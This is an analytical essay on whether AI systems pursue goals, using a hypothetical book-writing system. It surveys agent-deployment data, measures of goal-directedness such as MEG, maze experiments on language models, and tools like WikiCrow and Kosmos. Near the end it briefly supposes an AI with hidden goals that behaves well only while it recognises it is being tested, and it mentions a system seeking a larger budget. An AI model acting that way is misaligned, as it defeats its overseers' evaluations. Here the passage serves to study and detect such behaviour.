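AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes a more direct route. Anyone with a good planning tool can repeatedly ask it for actions that would make X more likely and have a program carry them out. The planner may have no goal of its own, but the combined system is an agent that pursues X, and it becomes more effective as the planner improves.

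The fixed-pipeline version also runs in a loop, so it matters what the loop repeats.

| Loop | Instruction | What determines the next action | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed task** | Summarise the new papers every night | The clock and the list of new papers | When somebody cancels it |
| **Text target** | Revise until every sentence matches its source | The mismatches still in the draft | When none remain |
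| **Outcome target** | Keep acting until the book has 100,000 readers | Whatever is likely to add readers | When enough people are reading |

Ordinary software can now repeat a task or keep trying to reach a target. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains the /goal command in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user types a condition, such as "all the tests pass". After each turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether Claude has met the condition, hasn't met it yet, or never can. If Claude hasn't met it yet, it starts another turn, using the smaller model's reason as guidance. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the /loop command, which can resend the same prompt at a fixed interval. A loop expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. Addy Osmani reports in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that OpenAI's Codex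 also has a goal mode.

The fixed-pipeline version resembles /loop with a fixed interval, but the name of the command doesn't determine whether a system has a goal. A system prompted every night to "do whatever will win the book more readers" would be pursuing an outcome, while a /goal condition that sentences match their sources concerns only the text. Even an instruction to win readers has limited effect if the system can only edit the manuscript.

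The loop argument therefore shows that a capable planner is easy to convert into an agent once somebody gives it access to the outside world, but not that most owners will want to convert their systems. AISafety.info replies that some people will build agents anyway, perhaps to become the creator of a new species or just for the heck of it.

### Reasons to keep the tool

Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse, but an unsafe agent may be considerably worse. Suppose an outcome-trained version would earn a publisher an extra $50,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a $10 million lawsuit. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $100,000 a year, so a sensible publisher would keep the fixed pipeline. This reply works for harms that the buyer can foresee and has to pay for. If the system slowly made a million readers overconfident about supplements, the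 publisher might never pay anything.

Buyers may also value predictability. A hospital that orders a monthly digest of drug trials wants the same checks every month, and an unexpected improvement in the procedure could take more time to deal with than it saved. Even a company that sells goal loops doesn't recommend them for everything. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes the Claude Code team's advice to start with the simplest solution.

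Law could make developers pay for harms that would otherwise fall on readers. A rule against training on sales figures would be easier to enforce than one against having goals, because an inspector can check what data the developer used. If every publisher followed the same rule, none would lose sales to a competitor that broke it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. He points to the US military, which insisted that it would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. The example shows how a promise can weaken under competition, though it concerns human control over the weapons, not whether they had goals.

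### What companies have deployed

If the economic argument is right, companies should be moving towards agents, and many are, at least by the usual definitions. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Chatbots remained much more common, with 47% of all respondents scaling them across the organisation, compared with about 20% for agents. According to Anthropic, the proportion of GitHub projects that use coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

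The effect on profits is harder to see. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's earnings to AI stayed at 37%. That figure covers all uses of AI, so it can't show whether agents are more profitable than tools.

These surveys also reveal little about how the systems work inside. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into production or pilot use. Sixteen had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One system helps clinicians get insurance approval by always looking up the patient's coverage first, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. The model completes each step by itself, but it can't change the steps. This is very close to the fixed-pipeline version, although its developers call it an agent. Only one team let its system explore without such constraints, and it did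 so in an isolated environment with rigorous checks.

The teams said they had given up capability in exchange for control and reliability. Only one of the 20 used models trained with reinforcement learning, the kind of training Gwern recommends. Others said that such training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. The exception was a system for scientific discovery, a field where Gwern would expect choosing the next experiment to help, but one case is too few to confirm his view.

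Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, mainly reporting results for 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among respondents who had compared agents with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred agents. This supports the commercial argument, but if the surveyed systems resembled those in the interviews, many of the preferred agents were fixed workflows. Most systems were also closely supervised, with 68% running for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample over-represents the researchers' own professional networks, and the data end in November 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole industry.

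It is unclear how long developers will keep these limits. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) links them to the unreliability of current models, which suggests that better models would make them unnecessary. Pan and colleagues think that human supervision could last as a deliberate design choice. Insurance approvals may suit a fixed order of steps however good the model becomes, because the procedure predates the software. The owner of a book that has to be reorganised after a retraction has a stronger reason to let the system plan.

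### More autonomy or more goals?

Growth in autonomy is easier to measure than growth in goal-directedness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause and that users had been giving existing models less freedom than they could handle.

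Users also supervised less closely as they gained experience. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, so the owner who leaves a system alone for ten years is still far from typical.

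None of these figures shows what the systems were trying to achieve, if anything. Anthropic also used Claude to rate nearly a million actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings within groups of similar actions. Routine checks that computer systems were working averaged 8.0, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. The checks resemble the backup program, while the trading is meant to produce a particular result in the world. The similar scores are good evidence that people already use highly autonomous AI for both kinds of work, though the evidence is limited because Claude produced the ratings and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

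Broader surveys can't distinguish between the two kinds of growth. McKinsey's survey, for example, defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. A respondent could answer yes for a system that plans how to file invoices or one that plans how to increase sales.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy and "goal complexity" as separate requirements for agency. It documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. To count as pursuing complex goals, a system had to take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. A planning version that searched a database, downloaded a paper and saved a summary could pass that test without having any preference about its readers. Because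 the index includes only systems that meet all its requirements for agency, it can't show whether agents are replacing tools. It also excludes products that work in a single domain, so a machine that wrote only science books would not appear in it.

Six of the 30 products in the index let businesses build agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes, then run with no human involved. Customers set the triggers, actions and limits beforehand. An agent that files each incoming email in the right folder could have the same level of autonomy as one that answers each email in whatever way is most likely to produce a sale. A better test of the economic argument would count how many customers specify a procedure and how many specify a result, then separate results that involve files from results that involve people.

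## The view that goals are in the eye of the observer

Sorting customers by whether they specify a procedure or a result would show what people ask of their systems, but not whether the systems have goals. Some philosophers doubt that this second question has a single correct answer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and an observer with a different model could reasonably reach a different verdict. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether the planning version wants its book.

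### The intentional stance

Much of this debate goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics to its parts. The *design stance* means assuming that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. The *intentional stance* means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat this way. He thought the intentional stance is justified when it makes predictions more accurate or easier to reach, and that any system whose behavior can be predicted well enough this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

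Assuming that the fixed-pipeline version wants accurate books is a poor way to predict its behavior. When an important paper is behind a paywall, anyone who wanted an accurate book would look for a free copy, but this system logs an error and moves on. A programmer who had read the scaffold would have predicted that.

The planning version's scaffold is much less useful for predicting what the system will do, because it mostly passes the outline to the model and carries out the reply. An engineer could predict the system's next step by running a copy of the model, but only with the same papers. Someone taking the intentional stance doesn't need the papers. They can predict that if a journal retracts a trial next year, the chapters relying on it will change, even before anyone knows which trial it will be. So by Dennett's standard, the planning version wants accurate books and the fixed-pipeline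 version doesn't.

It is harder to say exactly what goal the planning version has. Its goal could be to write sentences that match their sources or sentences that are true, and both descriptions predict the same behavior until a source contains an error. Suppose a journal misprints a dose of 5 milligrams as 50, and the system knows the usual dose from other papers. It will copy the 50 if its goal is to match the source, and correct it if its goal is to write what is true.

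*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues from physics that the observer plays a part in goal-directed behavior even in simple cases. A football that could have been anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal, so many starting points lead to one end point. Entropy, which roughly measures how many arrangements a system could be in, has fallen. But the laws of physics are reversible, so the paper attributes the fall to how an observer describes the system. The point is sound, but some descriptions are still better than others. Two observers who agree to track the ball's position will also agree on whether it keeps ending up in the goal.

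### Would it act differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for goals by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that fits a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

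In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter lowers that to 10% and lets the mouse learn over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, its rule for choosing depends on where the cheese tends to be. Moving the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge would not reveal this, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, enough experiments of this kind reveal which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

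An experimenter could test the planning version in the same way. Suppose researchers stop answering emails but start sending data to anyone who fills in a form, and the system reads about the change. If it switches from emails to forms, it was writing the emails to get data. Then suppose booksellers begin to favour alarming titles, and the system reads about this too. If it leaves its titles alone, it wasn't choosing them for sales. The fixed-pipeline version would change nothing in either case. Passing the test requires much less than having all six of Ngo's traits, and Kenton and colleagues say the systems Ngo has in mind are agentic in a much stronger sense.

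However, the result depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished model generally isn't, because its behaviour is fixed.

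The boundary of an abandoned book-writing system is easier to draw than usual, because the designers have gone and only what they left running can still adapt. A version trained on outcomes, whose behavior was fixed after training, would not be an agent unless the owner had also left behind a script that retrained it on each year's sales.

A language model can also adapt without retraining, by responding to new information in its prompt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, grades systems by how they adapt. A thermostat doesn't adapt at all, a language model adapts to its context, and some robotic grippers go further by updating their own parameters after a failed grasp. The planning version could therefore pass the test without any change to the model inside it, as long as the new information reached its prompt.

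### Giving goal-directedness a score

Kenton and colleagues' test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if its choices are much easier to predict when we assume that it pursues that goal.

The tester first names a candidate goal as a utility function U. For each level of success that a system could reach, the tester then works out the most random way of behaving that reaches it. Keeping the behaviour as random as possible avoids building in assumptions about anything except the pursuit of U. For a single decision, the resulting behaviour gives option d in situation s the probability

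p(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of d and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β measures how reliably the system picks options that serve U. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. The tester finds the β that best predicts the system's actual choices and compares the prediction with random guessing. With k options, the score is

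MEG = average of ln p(d | s) − ln(1/k).

When there are several decisions, the tester adds up the terms. The score is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because a β half as large gives the same prediction. A system always scores 0 for anything it cannot affect.

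### Accuracy and citations

Now suppose that the book-writing system repeatedly chooses between two sentences about a trial, and picks the accurate one 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that sentence a probability of 0.9, so the average log probability of the system's choices is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.

Random guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.693. The system's score for accuracy is the difference, about 0.37 nats. Ten such choices give about 3.7 nats, so the record would typically be about 40 times as probable for a system that favoured accuracy at this rate as for one that chose at random.

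Suppose also that the accurate sentence would raise the book's citations in half of the cases and lower them in the other half. The system has this information, but its choices don't depend on it. It picks the sentence that raises citations 90% of the time in the first half and 10% of the time in the second, or 50% overall. No β predicts these choices better than β = 0, which is random guessing, so the score for citations is 0. The system is therefore directed at accuracy, which is a property of its text, and not at the outcome of more citations.

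The system must be able to see the effect on citations. Otherwise, it would score 0 even if it would have pursued citations given the chance. The mix of cases can also affect the same system's score, even when its choices still depend only on accuracy.

| Candidate goal | Cases in which the accurate sentence raises citations | How often the system's choice serves the goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
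| **Accuracy** | Any share | 90% | 0.37 |
| **Citations** | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **Citations** | 90% | 82% | 0.22 |
| **Citations** | None | 10% | 0.37 |

A system that ignores citations still scores 0.22 for them when accuracy usually raises citations. The score rises to 0.37 when accuracy always lowers citations, because MEG treats a system that reliably works against a goal as directed with respect to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The even split is the informative test because it removes the correlation between accuracy and citations. An experimenter who only watched the system might never see such a split, since good books often attract citations.

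MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that could shorten a search for distant goals. If a system's choices are connected to a later outcome only through some earlier variables, the system must score at least as highly for those variables as for the outcome. For example, if a chapter can affect prescriptions only by changing what doctors believe, a system that aims at prescriptions must also appear to aim at doctors' beliefs. A tester who found a score of 0 for every possible goal concerning those beliefs would not need to wait a year for the prescriptions.

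### Objections to judging goals from behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese from MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. No route is then better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Without cheese, the mouse's MEG would be 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in that setting, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. This seems to be a limit of the experiment, not of the idea of a goal. If a book-writing system has no way of affecting citations, a test can't show whether it would try to, so the tester should give it choices that affect them.

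Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, or it might want to get the cheese now and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell a goal with a certain list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition added. The misprinted dose separates two descriptions of the planning version, but many others would remain. A system that corrects the misprint might want true sentences on any subject or only on drugs, and each new experiment would leave some pair of descriptions untested.

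Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If each can see what the other decides, a mouse that heads away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's behaviour depends on which it guesses. The methods available for such cases need computing time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Two book-writing systems that read and answer each other's editions would pose the same difficulty. But a goal that takes too much computing time to measure may still exist, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that there is no goal. They take the difficulty as a sign that the models are inadequate.

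The example of the two sentences answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case. Once the tester has named accuracy and citations, anyone who does the calculation on the same choices will get 0.37 and 0, whether the observer thinks of the system as an author or a filing cabinet. They could accept this and reply that the tester had already settled the difficult part by deciding what to measure.

### Do language models use all of their ability?

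A low score can also mean that a system is trying but isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result).

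Suppose a model has to stack two of several blocks into the tallest tower it can. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and the model's tower is 16.5 cm tall. The model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to estimate what each model could do. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10%, so doing the task carefully meant averaging several measurements. Some tasks also included irrelevant passages from Wikipedia and random mistakes in carrying out the model's instructions.

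Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model and not only the task the observer chose.

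All eight models are now old, but the method would still be useful to the owner of a book-writing system, because a model that checks a single sentence carefully might check carelessly when it has a whole chapter to finish. A high score would show that the model applied its ability to the task, not that it had a goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues tested only for the goal given in the prompt, and they note that a model may also have learned to keep its answers short, which would compete with careful measurement.

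### Looking inside the model

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a model's internal activity can show which goal it is pursuing when its behaviour fits several. Two systems could pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes, so a detector built for one might fail on the other. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without any internal representation of cheese.

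They tested the idea by training up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then training a classifier to tell from each network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking for goals inside larger models. Networks can store the same skill in different places, so their parameters are hard to compare, but researchers usually study the activity inside one network as it runs. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing an outcome.

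Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both kinds of test. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move one square at a time through a maze written as text. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change the model's performance, as we would expect if it was responding to the route rather than to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the end every time.

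Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who said only that the model wanted to reach the end would predict most of its moves but miss this pattern in its mistakes.

They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a blurred map, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were good moves on the recovered map, so many of the errors may have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the recovered map at every maze size, perhaps because the map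 could show only one position for the model and one for the goal. Changing the internal activity also had little effect unless the researchers changed every layer at once, so they couldn't show that the map was causing the moves.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a language model in a maze with a key and a door and tried to infer from its moves which squares it valued. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that searches for values that would explain observed choices. Before the model reasoned about its move, the inferred values predicted 29% of moves in situations kept back for testing, barely above the 25% expected by chance. After it reasoned, they predicted 45%.

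Those figures give limited support to the claim that the model was pursuing something. The technique used only the square each move led to, so it could have missed longer plans. But it recovered values much better from the moves of a program that always took the best route, which suggests that the language model's choices were less orderly. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into the wall. Someone who took the intentional stance would have predicted those moves wrongly, even with perfect knowledge of what the model believed and wanted.

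*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes experiments to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. The planning version would be easy to test this way because its outline is a text file that anyone can edit. Somebody could delete the chapter on surgery from the outline. If the system then left surgery out, the file was storing that part of its aim. If the system put the chapter back, the aim was stored somewhere else.

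### Who chooses the candidate goals?

In all of these tests, a person first chooses what to look for. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goal from its movements. The program can't learn goals outside the set its designers gave it, and the beginning of a path usually fits several explanations. If a book-writing system had the goal of pleasing one particular journal, a program that could choose only between accuracy and sales could not identify that goal.

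A tester using MEG can leave the utility function open and let an algorithm look for the one that best explains the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid where a policy earned a reward for reaching any square in a target region. As they enlarged the region, the policy's score for the stated goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. With the utility function left open, the policy still scored high, because the algorithm found the narrower, unstated goal of reaching the nearest target squares.

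The tester still has to choose which variables the goal could be about. If the system aims at something the tester didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low. If the variables include the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same input can get the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The score of 0.37 is informative because the tester named accuracy as the goal before looking at the sentences. A tester who was free to invent any goal afterwards could have found one to fit almost any choice of sentences.

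Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe systems in realistic simulations than try to attribute goals to them. An owner could run the book-writing system through ten simulated years of papers and readers before releasing it, and look for harmful patterns such as a steady drift towards alarming titles. This would catch some dangers that no list of goals included, without anyone having to decide what the system wanted. But somebody would still have to choose which readers to simulate and which effects to record. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that real use will also drift away from what the simulation was modelled on.

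They accept that the existing measures may still be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions. For many safety questions, these measures may be enough. An owner who wants to know whether a system chooses its words to raise sales doesn't need a complete account of its desires, because sales are already the outcome of interest.

The owner can also test for instrumental goals without guessing what further goals they might serve. Suppose the planning version repeatedly chooses between two outlines that are equally good for the book, and it can see that adopting one of them would give it a larger budget. If it picks that outline 90% of the time, it scores 0.37 for budget, whatever it would use the money for. A score of 0 would be less conclusive. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with hidden goals might behave well in a test because doing so served those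 goals, so a system that recognised the test could choose between the outlines at random until the test was over.

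## Do systems that write from scientific papers need goals?

An owner who can't rely on such a test can look instead at how a system chooses its steps. Several existing systems do part of the book-writing system's job, and their developers have explained who or what makes each choice. The two sides disagree about whether writing an accurate book from papers requires planning towards a result, as Soares's argument about long tasks implies. The developers' accounts provide some evidence on that question.

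### Beta Writer: a whole book without a plan

Beta Writer's book on lithium-ion batteries (2019) is old for the field, but it shows how much a system can do by following a fixed sequence of steps. *Die Schreib-Maschine* (Schwenkenbecher, 2020) describes those steps, drawing on an interview with Christian Chiarcos, the computational linguist who led the team at Goethe University.

The team gathered papers from Springer Nature's library and kept the 1,086 that contained keywords supplied by subject experts. The program then compared the papers' text and repeatedly grouped the most similar ones until it had a tree. The branches became chapters and sections, and papers that resembled few others were left out. The user set the number of chapters and the length of each summary. The finished book summarises more than 150 articles, according to the publisher's page for *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Beta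 Writer, 2019).

To write a summary, the program picked out a paper's most important sentences using a neural network and an older graph-based method. It deleted parts of each sentence, replaced others and rearranged the rest according to the grammar. If the new sentence differed enough from the original, the book did not mark it as a quotation, but always cited the source in a footnote.

Smithsonian Magazine reported that the program had compiled the introductions, quotations and references without human intervention, but people had done a good deal of work beforehand. Chemists and battery experts at Springer Nature had compared several versions of the draft, and the team had adjusted the balance between the two methods to suit the experts, who cared more about technical accuracy than style. So people chose the topic, designed the steps and judged what counted as a good summary, and the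 program never had to decide what to do next.

Reviewers found the book usable but hard to read. Springer Nature had left the text unedited to show the limits of the technology. Chemistry World's *The first machine-generated book in chemistry is here* criticized the opening paragraph for packing 18 references into 250 words. Axios noted that many sections were a single paragraph about a single paper. Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University, told Axios that the real advance would be a system that could understand several texts and combine their ideas, and that nobody was close to building one.

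The reviewer for Chemistry World also wrote that Beta Writer had no agency, desire, ambition or inherent bias. The first three seem right, but bias doesn't require any of them. Schwenkenbecher explains that heavy funding for one approach produces many similar papers about it, and the program then gives that approach more of the book. Chiarcos said that the program didn't create the distortion but couldn't correct for it. Only an expert who went through the literature by hand could do that.

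A program can therefore write a footnoted, 247-page science book without planning anything. But Beta Writer did not have to reconcile conflicting papers, the hardest part of the job, because each section summarised only one paper.

### WikiCrow: a fixed outline with choices inside it

WikiCrow writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built it on PaperQA, a program that answers questions from scientific papers. In *WikiCrow*, Rodriques (2023) reported that the first version had drafted articles on 15,616 genes in a few days, drawing on 871,000 papers. In a sample of 100 statements, about 9% were incorrect.

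*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version and a more careful evaluation. For every gene, an ordinary script runs a fixed pipeline. It asks the same four questions, about the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. Another request produces an overview, and the script joins the sections together. An average article has about 1,200 words, takes eight minutes to produce and costs $4.48.

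Inside each section, the order of work is open. PaperQA2, the newer version of the engine, lets a language model choose among four tools:

- **Paper search:** the model writes keywords, and the program fetches about a dozen candidate papers and splits them into passages.
- **Gather evidence:** the program finds the passages closest to the question, and a model summarises each one and rates its relevance out of 10.
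- **Citation traversal:** starting from papers with a passage rated 8 or higher, the program looks for papers that they cite or that cite them.
- **Generate answer:** a model writes the section from the best summaries, citing a source for each part, or replies that it can't answer.

If the first search for a gene finds little because older papers use a different name for it, the model can find that name in one of the papers and search again. Its instructions are to write the answer once it has at least five pieces of evidence from multiple sources, or after a few tries. To help the model decide, the program reports how many papers and how much evidence the model has, and what the work has cost.

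PaperQA2's searches also turn up papers behind paywalls, which it skips. The planning version of the book-writing system might have emailed the researchers, but PaperQA2 has no tool for sending email. Although it plans its reading, it treats a missing paper much as the fixed-pipeline version would.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

To compare WikiCrow with human writers, Skarlinski and colleagues had it write articles on genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. They removed formatting that would have revealed whether a statement came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia, shuffled the statements, and paid four experts to check each one against the papers it cited. The experts graded 375 statements, 340 of which were suitable for the comparison.

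| Result | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited and supported** | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| **Cited but unsupported** | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| **No citation** | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Much of WikiCrow's advantage came from better reasoning. Skarlinski and colleagues found 12 statements in its articles that contradicted or went beyond their sources, compared with 26 in Wikipedia's. The two sets of articles had similar numbers of misplaced citations.

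The experts judged whether the cited papers supported a statement, not whether it was true. The book-writing system uses the same standard of accuracy, so the result is directly relevant, but an article that faithfully repeats a mistaken paper would pass. Grading was somewhat subjective, since experts disagreed about 9 of the 40 statements that more than one of them checked. The test covered short passages on a subject that suits a standard outline, so it can't show whether a long argument is coherent.

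The same team built ContraCrow to find papers that disagree, a step that Beta Writer lacked. It extracts the claims from a paper, then uses PaperQA2 to look for contradictions and rate each one on an 11-point scale. In 93 biology papers, it flagged an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of 100 flagged claims. Without seeing the reasoning, experts agreed with ContraCrow on about 60% of claims and with one another on about 76%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow is overconfident. It can evidently find many real conflicts in the literature, but it also reports some that aren't there, and a book-writing system would print those unchecked.

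### Does choosing the next search help?

Skarlinski and colleagues also compared PaperQA2 with a version that always searched, then gathered evidence, then answered. They tested both on 248 multiple-choice questions, written so that each answer appeared in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The fixed-sequence version was significantly less accurate. Skarlinski and colleagues attribute PaperQA2's advantage to its ability to change its keywords based on how many relevant papers it had found.

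This is close to the experiment that the dispute needs, but the fixed version also lacked citation traversal, which a programmer could have put into the fixed sequence. When the researchers removed only that tool from PaperQA2, it found the right paper significantly less often, and its accuracy probably fell too, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.069). Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing tool rather than the lack of freedom.

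PaperQA2 also made little use of its freedom to search again, averaging 1.26 searches per question in its most accurate runs, or about one extra search for every four questions. A fixed rule such as "search again with new keywords if fewer than five passages are relevant" might provide much of the same benefit. The experiment didn't include such a rule, and it tested answers to questions, not whole articles.

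The test also showed that such a system can make fewer mistakes by declining to answer some questions. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, about the same as the 67.7% for people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. But it declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and 85.2% of the answers it did give were right, compared with 73.8% for the people. A book-writing system could raise its accuracy in the same way, by leaving out whatever it can't support, but the book would have more gaps.

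### Kosmos: a planner with a question to answer

WikiCrow's published results come from GPT-4-generation models. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White, who supervised it, have since built a more ambitious system at the company Edison Scientific. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which searches the literature as only one part of a research project. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it then works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

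In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks, each a literature search or a data analysis, and adds summaries of the results to a structured record. It uses that record to propose the next cycle's tasks. Mitchener and colleagues call the record a world model, but it is a shared store of findings, whereas Bengio uses the term for a set of theories and probabilities. When the system determines that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports and links every statement to a paper or to the code that produced it.

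In one run, a scientist asked why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where one of the first signs of Alzheimer's disease appears, become vulnerable with age. The data came from mice aged 6 to 28 months. Kosmos found that a gene called *Atp10a* became less active in these neurons as the mice grew older. It considered whether related genes might be making up for the loss, but nine of them had also become less active. It proposed that the reduced activity of the whole gene family leaves a signal exposed on the surface of the neurons, which prompts immune cells to consume them. The researchers found the same pattern in an independent dataset, though the changes were smaller.

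Nobody could have written those steps down beforehand, because each depended on the result of the previous one. Kosmos handles surprises much as the planning version does, and it keeps returning to the scientist's question. Anyone who accepts Soares's definition should say that Kosmos wants to answer that question.

Planning on this scale didn't make the reports reliable enough to publish unread. Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three representative reports and asked experts to check them without seeing the code or papers the statements were based on. The experts found 79.4% accurate, but accuracy varied widely by type of statement.

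| Type of statement | Accurate | Number of statements (calculated from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| **Results of data analysis** | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| **Findings from the literature** | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| **Interpretations combining the two** | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

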